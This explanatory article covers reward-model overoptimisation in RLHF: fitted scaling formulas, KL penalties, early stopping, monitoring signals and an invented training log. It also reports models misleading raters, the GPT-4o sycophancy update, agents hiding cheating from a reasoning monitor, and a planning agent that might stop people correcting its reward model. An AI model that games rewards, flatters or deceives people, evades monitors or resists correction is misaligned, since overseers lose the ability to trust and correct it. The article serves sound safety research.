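Gao and colleagues measured movement by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and looked for simple formulas that fitted the results. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where log is the natural logarithm. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curves and differ between the two methods. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means that the reward model's errors cancel those gains sooner.

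The true reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / (2β)

and the true reward there is α² / (4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at a d of 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, and the true reward is 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so a developer would reach this peak by choosing from about 1,400 replies per prompt.

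For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

where the true reward is β times d. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, d is exp(1.5), or about 4.5. The KL divergence is then about 20 and the true reward about 1.79.

A developer can't use the same KL limit for reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain, and also to do the same damage.

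The reinforcement learning formula also gives the reward lost by stopping too early or too late. A policy that stops at x times the peak distance keeps a fraction x(1 − log x) of the peak reward, whatever α and β are. It keeps 85% at half the peak distance, 89% at 1.5 times, 61% at twice, and nothing at about 2.7 times. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a policy that peaks after 1,000 steps would keep most of its gain after 1,500 steps but none after about 2,700.

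Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, not from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the peak. As Gao and colleagues increased the reward model's size, the α for reinforcement learning stayed the same and β fell steadily. The peak distance depends exponentially on α/β, so a small fall in β moves the peak much further out. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 20 to 41 and the true reward there from 1.79 to 2.24.

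More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. Policy size mattered less. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one of 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

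A developer could try to predict the peak in true reward from a few early measurements. Dividing the reinforcement learning formula by d gives α − β log d, so two measurements of the true reward are enough to find both coefficients. In the example, the true reward is 1.45 at a d of 2 and 1.68 at a d of 3, which correctly puts the peak at a KL divergence of 20. But if the second measurement is too high by 0.1, the predicted peak moves to 51, and stopping there would give a true reward of 1.52 instead of 1.79. The developer can therefore use early measurements to estimate a range for the peak, but still has to check the policy as it approaches that range.

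Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate what updates are worth. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a refitted reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is βd log k more than without updates. In the example, four rounds that each stop at the peak would gain 7.2 in total, compared with 1.79 for one. This is probably far too optimistic. Wolf and colleagues found only small gains after about three rounds for most methods, although their best method restarted the policy each time, so its distances did not add up. The formula also promises unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds, because of its infinite slope at the start.

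### The decline with human judges

The gold model's scores are sometimes questionable. Gao and colleagues show answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one ranked highest by the proxy reward model was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Of 1,000 answers, the top-ranked one was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, the top-ranked one described how a pothole lets in water and damages vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

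However, human judges had already confirmed the general pattern. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a range of summarisation policies on one frozen reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Policies that had moved a little from the starting policy wrote better summaries than it did, but those that had moved further wrote worse ones, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. The experiment covered one task and used an early version of their reward model, so it supports the rise and fall in quality but not the exact formulas.

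Later work found the same pattern in direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two of these other methods on Reddit summaries, using policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. The win rate generally rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose KL limits, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

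The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, although a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The largest policy showed little or no overoptimisation with one of the three methods, IPO, which trains the policy towards a fixed margin between the two replies instead of an ever larger one. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the decline.

The explanation is different here, because no reward model scores the policy's new replies. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose one labeller prefers reply A to reply B and another prefers B to A. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B have changed relative to each other. A policy that writes each half the time can therefore have the same loss as one that almost always writes a third reply that no labeller has judged.

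### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it may not improve the policy at a given distance. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty raised the frozen reward model's score at a given KL divergence without measurably raising the gold score. The penalty stopped the policy from moving further, much as ending training early would have, though they warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

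Lambert writes instead that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence but requires more training steps. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, also saw higher win rates when they raised the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1. But they plotted the win rate against training time, and a policy under a stronger penalty has moved less after the same number of steps, so their result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding.

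Choosing the penalty is as hard as choosing when to stop. Suppose the reward model's score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d, and the penalty subtracts λ times the KL divergence. The policy then maximises 1.2d − λd², which is highest at d = 0.6/λ. In the reinforcement learning example, a λ of 0.134 would stop the policy where the true reward peaks. Halving λ would double d, which would raise the KL divergence to 80 and reduce the true reward from 1.79 to 1.10.

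Early stopping is more flexible, because the developer can save the policy at intervals and choose among the saved versions afterwards. It requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a run when its score on an outside evaluation falls twice in a row, and keeping the best saved version. In a simulation, this rule caught 99% of the runs that were exploiting the reward model and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% of the exploiting runs. Stopping every run at a fixed point caught all of them, but cut short 65% of the healthy runs.

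Zhang and colleagues generated all their training curves artificially. In the healthy runs, quality rose throughout apart from noise, so two falls in a row are rare. If quality levels off and the evaluation is noisy, ten evaluations will include two consecutive falls about 77% of the time by chance. These chance falls do no harm if the policy has stopped improving, but slow improvement can look the same. A developer should therefore also consider how large the falls are compared with the measurement error.

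Evaluations also need to be frequent. In the simulation, evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned compute, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%, because the runs were nearly over before two falls could occur.

### Bounded rewards

Another way to limit exploitation is to give very high scores little more reward than high ones. Fu and colleagues set the reward to the probability, according to the reward model, that people prefer the new reply to a reference reply to the same prompt. They calculate this probability from the two replies' scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. Raising the new reply's score from 3 to 6 points above the reference increases this reward only from 0.95 to 0.998, whereas it would add 3 points if the reward were the raw score.

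The experiment used a 2-billion-parameter policy and a language model as the judge. The table gives length-corrected win rates (%) against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2. The best saved policy is the one with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

| Reward | Best saved policy | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 70.5 | 0.1 |
| Score from weight-averaged reward models | 70.0 | 60.7 |
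| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 69.0 | 67.0 |
| Bounded reward | 69.4 | 70.8 |

The bounded reward prevented a complete collapse but didn't produce a better policy than stopping ordinary training at the right time, though it makes the timing matter less. It also remained effective over a second pass, unlike weight averaging and rescaling. Fu and colleagues still expect exploitation if training continues long enough, since a higher score always increases the reward at least slightly.

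Unstable training may have caused part of the collapse. Large rewards make the value function harder to learn, and Fu and colleagues saw no exploitation with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has no value function. A developer who uses GRPO may therefore gain less from bounding the reward.

### Starting from a cautious policy

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that reinforcement learning is less safe when it starts from a policy that has stayed close to well-tested behaviour. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three levels of caution, where more caution means a stronger pull towards the original model. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on the average score of three frozen reward models, and measured true performance by the share of correct answers to school maths problems.

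Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by adding up the periods in which the reward model's score was ahead of true performance, each relative to its starting value. The total was 31 for the least cautious policy, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most cautious. They argue that caution makes a policy's replies less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to improve its true performance and steers it towards the reward models' errors.

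The evidence for this is weak. The experiment has only three levels of caution, and Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs. Three results would fall in rising order by chance one time in six. The variety of the policies' outputs was almost the same at all three levels, although the proof in their appendix implies that more caution should increase it. The KL penalty during reinforcement learning also grew with the level of caution, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the starting policy. For most of training, the reward model's relative score was behind the true performance, and the damage measure ignores those periods.

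A cautious starting policy could still cause problems, for instance if its replies are so uniform that new comparisons add little to the reward model's training. But these results don't give a developer a reason to make the starting policy less cautious.

### Signals to monitor

None of these limits shows where the true reward peaks, so the developer has to watch for exploitation during training. Five signals are practical, and each misses different kinds of exploitation.

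| Signal | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People compare current replies with older ones | Whether the policy is still improving | Faults that people don't notice, and exploits on rare prompts |
| Reward model's accuracy on newly labelled pairs of current replies | Whether its scores still match people's choices | An exploit that appears in both replies of nearly every pair |
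| Score from a held-out reward model | Gains that depend on one model's errors | Errors that both models share |
| Length and repetition | Common exploits, at almost no cost | Exploits in replies of normal length and wording |
| Growth of the KL divergence | How far and how fast the policy has moved | Whether the movement is good or bad |

The developer can track the last three automatically at short intervals and collect human comparisons less often. A sudden jump in any of the three is a reason to collect comparisons early. According to Lambert, a very large KL divergence can also indicate a bug.

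Length is worth monitoring because reward models often overrate it. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Monitoring length and repetition would not have revealed the exploit in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, where the reward model overrated apologies. There, the policy's hidden states clearly differed between eight exploiting replies and eight normal ones. Hidden states could become a further signal, but a developer would first need examples of the exploit, and sixteen replies are too few to tell how well the signal works.

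A held-out reward model should learn from comparisons that the first one never used, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment with split data. Scoring new prompts with the same reward model is not enough, because it makes the same errors on them. Automatic measures can also stop matching labellers' judgements as the policy changes. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from policies trained by imitation. On summaries from the policy trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

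Developers who use DPO can't rely on its training statistics either. Among policies of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately a policy's probabilities ranked the replies in a comparison and how good its own replies were.

Human comparisons on random prompts can miss a rare exploit, so the developer can also send labellers some of the highest-scoring replies, which tend to include badly overrated ones. Comparisons of these replies should be counted separately so that they don't distort the overall win rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also recommends adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Ensemble disagreement and the maximum mean discrepancy can supplement these checks, and the relearning test is useful before reusing a reward model for a new policy.

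### An invented training log

Suppose a developer has just refitted a chatbot's reward model and checks the policy every 200 updates. At each check, people compare 400 current replies with replies from the policy as it was at the refit, which gives the current policy's win rate. They also compare 400 pairs of current replies, and the developer counts how often the reward model predicts their choices. The reward model and a held-out reward model both score the current replies. The table shows both scores relative to their values at the refit.

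| Updates | Score | Held-out score | Accuracy on new pairs | Win rate | KL since refit | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70% | 50% | 0 | 180 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 69% | 59% | 1 | 185 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 67% | 65% | 4 | 200 |
| 600 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 61% | 66% | 9 | 235 |
| 800 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 54% | 60% | 16 | 290 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 49% | 52% | 25 | 360 |

The score rises by 0.4 at every check, and the square root of the KL divergence also rises steadily, so neither helps detect exploitation.

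At update 400, accuracy has fallen by 3 points, which could be chance because the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points. At update 600 it has fallen by 9 points, which is unlikely to be chance. The win rate is still at its highest, but it has almost stopped rising, while replies are getting longer and the held-out score is falling behind.

Accuracy can also fall because the policy's replies have improved and become harder to tell apart. To check this, the developer has a second person label the same pairs. If people agree with each other as often as they did at the refit, the pairs have not become harder and the drop comes from the reward model. The developer should also look at the pairs the reward model got wrong. If it scored the longer reply higher in 80% of them, it is probably overrating length.

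Another check is to compare the actual win rate with the one predicted by the reward model's scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gain of 0.4 predicts a win rate of 60%, and people chose the new replies 59% of the time. A gain of 1.2 predicts 77%, but the actual rate is 66%. By update 1,000, the predicted rate is 88% and the actual rate is 52%. This comparison can expose an exploit that has spread to every current reply, because the older replies don't contain it. Similarly, in experiments by Fu and colleagues, win rates matched the reward model's predictions at first but dropped suddenly once the predictions passed about 80%.

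The developer should pause at update 600, set some of the new comparisons aside for testing, add the rest to the training data and refit the reward model. Training can then continue from the policy saved at update 400 or 600, before longer replies had replaced the others. Waiting for a clear fall in the win rate would take longer, because even at update 800 the drop from 66% to 60% is less than twice the standard error.

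### A recent model with a fixed reward model

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open 106-billion-parameter language model without collecting new human labels. The final training stage used a downloaded reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which the team did not update. They put this stage after training with rewards that are harder to exploit, to limit how long the policy could optimise one that is easier to exploit.

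They also left out prompts with complex instructions or tasks that involve using tools, because the reward model couldn't reliably judge them. When they used prompts from one broader data set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They settled on 75,815 prompts from conversations with an assistant.

To discourage long replies, Chang and colleagues reduced the score of any reply over a certain length, but only if the score was positive. An overlong reply with a score of −1 therefore received no penalty. Since the zero point is only a convention, which long replies are penalised is partly arbitrary.

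They released the policy from iteration 29, although training continued after it, and they give no rule for choosing that iteration. If each iteration used one batch of 768 prompts, the policy had been trained on fewer than a third of the prompts by then. Its win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to open-ended prompts, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks they monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points.

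These results suggest that a short run on a fixed reward model can help without obvious damage elsewhere. But the curve that Chang and colleagues call held-out shows the same Skywork model's scores on new prompts, so it can't reveal errors in that model. The Arena-Hard win rates are better evidence because they come from a different judge, but they compare only the policies before and after the stage. Win rates for several saved policies, with human comparisons for a few of them, would show whether iteration 29 came before or after the peak.

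## Exploitation that continues despite updates

Some exploitation continues despite frequent updates. Wolf and colleagues still found overoptimisation after four rounds, and online training kept collapsing until Asghari and colleagues changed their policy's update rule. Updating can also fail because the policy influences what people label, because labellers make mistakes, or because some harm could happen before anyone labels it. More frequent updates would not fix these problems.

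### A policy that shapes its own reward model

Once retrained, the reward model depends on replies that the policy wrote. Ordinary reinforcement learning ignores this influence and treats the current reward model as fixed. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that this can cause "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting replies reinforces those errors.

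Let θ be the policy's weights and φ*(θ) the weights that the reward model would have after a refit on that policy's replies. Let J be the policy's average score minus its KL penalty. If the policy took its influence into account, it would follow the gradient

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

Standard RLHF updates the policy using only the term ∂J/∂θ. It leaves out the product after that term, which measures how a change in the policy would change the refitted reward model, and how that would change the policy's score.

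In the earlier example, where the true reward is 4a − a² and peaks at 2, the policy can move past the peak even if the reward model is refitted after every tiny step. Suppose that people always compare the policy's current behaviour, a, with a fixed reference behaviour at 0, and that the reward model is a line through zero, w × a. With unlimited labels, each refit gets the difference in reward between a and 0 exactly right, which makes w equal to 4 − a. This slope is positive until a reaches 4, so the policy stops there. The true reward at 4 is 0, which is worse than the 1.75 it started with at 0.5. The full gradient adds the missing term, −a, to the ordinary term, 4 − a. The sum is 4 − 2a, the true slope, which would stop the policy at 2.

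A developer can avoid the problem in this example by having people compare current behaviours with each other. The fitted slope is then 4 − 2a, and the ordinary update is enough. Gauthier and colleagues draw the second reply in each pair from a fixed reference policy in both their analysis of comparisons and their language-model experiment. Asghari and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues had the current policy write both replies, so their results don't show this version of the failure.

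Following the full gradient is also risky, because it can favour replies that make the next reward model give higher scores, whether or not people like those replies. Gauthier and colleagues argue, however, that the overall effect is self-correcting, because a policy that accounts for the refit will avoid replies whose scores the refit will lower.

Foresighted policy optimisation, a practical correction, estimates how training the reward model on a reply would change that reply's score, and adds a multiple of this change to the reward. It ignores the effect on other replies' scores. An overrated reply therefore gets a penalty before the refit, and an underrated one gets a bonus. One variant calculates the change from the true reward, while the other requires only two successive versions of the reward model. If the last update lowered a reply's score from 2.0 to 1.7, the second variant treats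 the reply as still overrated and lowers its reward further.

The strength of the correction needs tuning. In the example, the version that knows the true reward adds

−γ × (wa − true reward) × a²

The policy stops exactly at the peak when γ is 0.25, at about 2.5 when γ is 0.1, and at about 1.4 when γ is 1.

### Testing the correction

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the correction on a problem in which behaviour consists of ten numbers and the true reward has one sharp peak. The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away. With the correction, which used the true reward in this test, the policy settled close to the peak. The pattern held over five runs.

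Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. Widening both hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated it. With the small network, keeping only the latest 500 samples didn't reliably help, but keeping every sample let ordinary training approach the peak. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by keeping all the comparisons. A developer should therefore try a larger reward model and keeping all of its training data before adding a correction to the policy's reward.

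The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and 500 prompts. The policy wrote eight replies to each prompt and learned to imitate the highest-scoring one, with or without the correction. A frozen copy of the starting model acted as the judge. A larger language model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common false answers. Excluding ties, the correction beat standard training in 63.2% of comparisons when it had access to the judge's preferences and in 54.6% when it did not. The comparison without access had ties on 374 of the 817 questions.

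The 63.2% overstates what a developer could expect. That version consulted the judge about all eight replies, while standard training used one comparison per prompt. A developer who could collect that many judgements could pick the reply the judge liked best. The judge also scored a reply by how probable it was under the starting model, so the correction favoured text that the starting model might have written anyway. Part of the gain may come from changing the policy less, and Gauthier and colleagues report no comparison with the starting model or a shorter run. In several of their published examples, the corrected policy avoided a false answer by declining to answer. It also declined to answer an easy question whose answer was the United Arab Emirates.

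The 54.6% figure is closer to what a developer could achieve, but it is weak evidence. The one-sided p-value of 0.029 accounts for chance differences between questions but not between training runs, and each method had only one run.

The theory also assumes strong convexity, meaning the reward model's loss curves upward in every direction and has a single minimum. Gauthier and colleagues found that this assumption was false at all 81 points they checked during training in the ten-number problem. Their simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one that accounted for the curvature. They describe the language-model experiment as a proof of concept of limited scale.

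### Faults that raters miss

New comparisons correct a reward model only if people recognise what is wrong. Suppose people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 60% of the time. With unlimited labels, a reward model trained under the Bradley-Terry model would score the wrong answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If people made this mistake only 40% of the time, the correct answer would score higher by the same margin. Collecting more labels therefore helps if people prefer the correct answer more often than not, but otherwise reinforces the wrong ranking.

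Training could push people from the second case into the first by making wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences and one trained on judgements of similar answers. The raters then judged outputs from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program.

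| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained models invented more persuasive evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read but still passed the few tests that raters wrote. Models trained directly on correctness did improve, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

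Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they acknowledge that their evidence is not comprehensive. They also stress that annotators' feedback differs from users' feedback, and doubt that one can learn much from the experiments about ordinary training on annotators' feedback.

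The increases in the table are therefore weak evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead. The figures from before training depend much less on the disputed setup, and they suggest a limit on what updating can fix. Before training, raters approved over 40% of the wrong answers to questions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people could read in the three minutes allowed. Wen and colleagues never updated the rewards during training, so they did not test whether new labels would have helped.

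Other experiments support the same conclusion but also have weaknesses. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the same benchmark, the replies contained more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. This shows that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls, but not that raters had become worse at spotting false answers.

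*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a more extreme reward based only on how far a model shifted a listener's belief. With stubborn listeners, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The listeners were apparently simulated, and few developers would reward persuasion alone. But a reward based on approval partly resembles this one whenever raters can't check a claim and must judge it by how convincing it sounds.

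### Helping raters judge better

Updating the reward model can work again if raters can learn to spot the fault. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people received hints from AI assistants that were either helpful or unhelpful. When they learned after each trial whether they had been right, their reliance on the unhelpful assistant's hints fell from 29% to 4%. Without this feedback, their ratings of the two assistants' hints did not differ significantly.

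The effect of feedback was less clear when people held a conversation with the assistant. With feedback, the unhelpful assistant's success rate at persuading them fell from 61% to 42%, but this drop could be due to chance. Even without feedback, the assistant persuaded people more often when it argued for a true answer (81% of the time) than for a false one (48%).

A developer can measure rater error by including questions with known answers in each round of labelling. The wrong answers shown to raters should come from the current policy, since its errors may have become more convincing. Suppose raters approve 40% of 200 wrong answers in an early round and 55% of 200 in a later one. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. In that case, the developer should spend the labelling budget on more time per answer, experts or tools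 for checking claims before buying more labels of the same kind.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

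The ratings came from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model in under a year, so the reward was not out of date in the usual sense. More ratings of the same kind would probably have reinforced the agreeable behaviour.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and had no specific test for sycophancy. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

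It is unclear how much of the problem the ratings caused, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and it called its explanation an early assessment. User feedback can still be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and feedback after the release helped to expose the problem.

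OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Long-term feedback gives users time to discover that flattering advice was bad, but it still measures what they like. OpenAI also decided to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. These two checks add a standard other than user approval, which updating the reward model more often would not do.

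### Exploitation that becomes less visible

Updates remove the exploits that people notice, so the ones that remain may be harder to see. Suppose a reward model overrates both needless apologies and invented facts. People reject answers with needless apologies 80% of the time but prefer answers with invented facts 60% of the time. After the reward model is refit on plenty of labels, a needless apology lowers a reply's score by about 1.39 points, while an invented fact still raises it by 0.41. The policy stops apologising but keeps inventing facts. The reward model now predicts people's choices well, so its accuracy on new comparisons does not reveal the problem.

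In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy and its evaluator can settle into a "newly obfuscated equilibrium" of exploitation, in which the two have adapted to each other until they share the same blind spots. They report no experiment of their own, and the work they cite supports the warning only indirectly.

The survey cites Wolf and colleagues' experiment on repeated retraining, which did not measure whether the remaining exploitation was harder to see. The survey's clearest example of concealment is Baker and colleagues' study of AI systems that write code. A monitor that read the systems' written reasoning detected cheating well. When training also rewarded the systems for satisfying the monitor, they learned to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning. Training against a detector can therefore hide a fault, but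 the detector in this study was not a reward model refitted on new human comparisons.

Wang, Tian and colleagues also cite work on how weak supervisors can leave part of a stronger model's behaviour unchecked. They cite *URPO* (2025), which trains one model both to answer and to judge, as evidence that rewards a model generates for itself often fail without human preference data. This is a reason to keep collecting human labels.

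The warning is plausible mainly because raters have blind spots. Wang, Tian and colleagues still recommend updating the reward model continually, as well as using several evaluators and training it against the policy's exploits. To look for hidden exploitation, a developer needs a check that does not share the raters' blind spots, such as experts who examine a small sample without a time limit.

### Harm on the first attempt

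In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, collecting labels throughout training corrected exploits because the policy repeated them. An agent that can plan might use its knowledge of the world to work out a sequence of actions that the reward model would score very highly, without ever having tried anything like it. If the first attempt does irreversible harm, labels collected afterwards can correct the reward model only after the damage is done.

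Random review would rarely help in time. If people review 1% of an agent's actions, they have a 99% chance of seeing an exploit that the agent uses 500 times, but only a 1% chance of seeing one that it uses once. The agent might also foresee that people will correct the reward model, and it would have a reason to stop them because the correction would prevent outcomes that the current model scores highly.

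This argument holds even if human judgement is perfect, as long as it is impractical for people to judge every action and a learned model has to judge the rest. It also requires that the reward model overrate some harmful outcome unlike anything in its training data, and that the agent be able to reach that outcome without practice.

The agent must also choose its plans by the reward model's score, or by something close to it. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, since a policy can learn to exploit a reward model without representing it. There is no particular reason to expect such a policy to seek out untested outcomes with high scores. The assumption is more likely to hold if developers build a system that searches through possible plans and ranks them with the reward model, or if a capable policy learns to predict what will score well.

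Online updating worked in several tested settings, including Atari games and simulated robots. But the worst an exploit could do in these experiments was lose some points, and the policy could always try again. The results support using updates against exploits that spread gradually and do little harm at first, but they provide little evidence about agents whose first mistake could be permanent.

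A better reward model might remove the danger if people would want even its highest-scoring outcomes. Without that assurance, a developer can have people judge an agent's plans before it carries them out. People can then label a harmful plan before it does any harm, but they have to foresee the consequences of a plan that may be long or unfamiliar. The developer can also block actions that are very different from those people have evaluated. Recognising that an action is unfamiliar should be easier than scoring it correctly, but a strict block would also rule out useful actions that nobody has evaluated.
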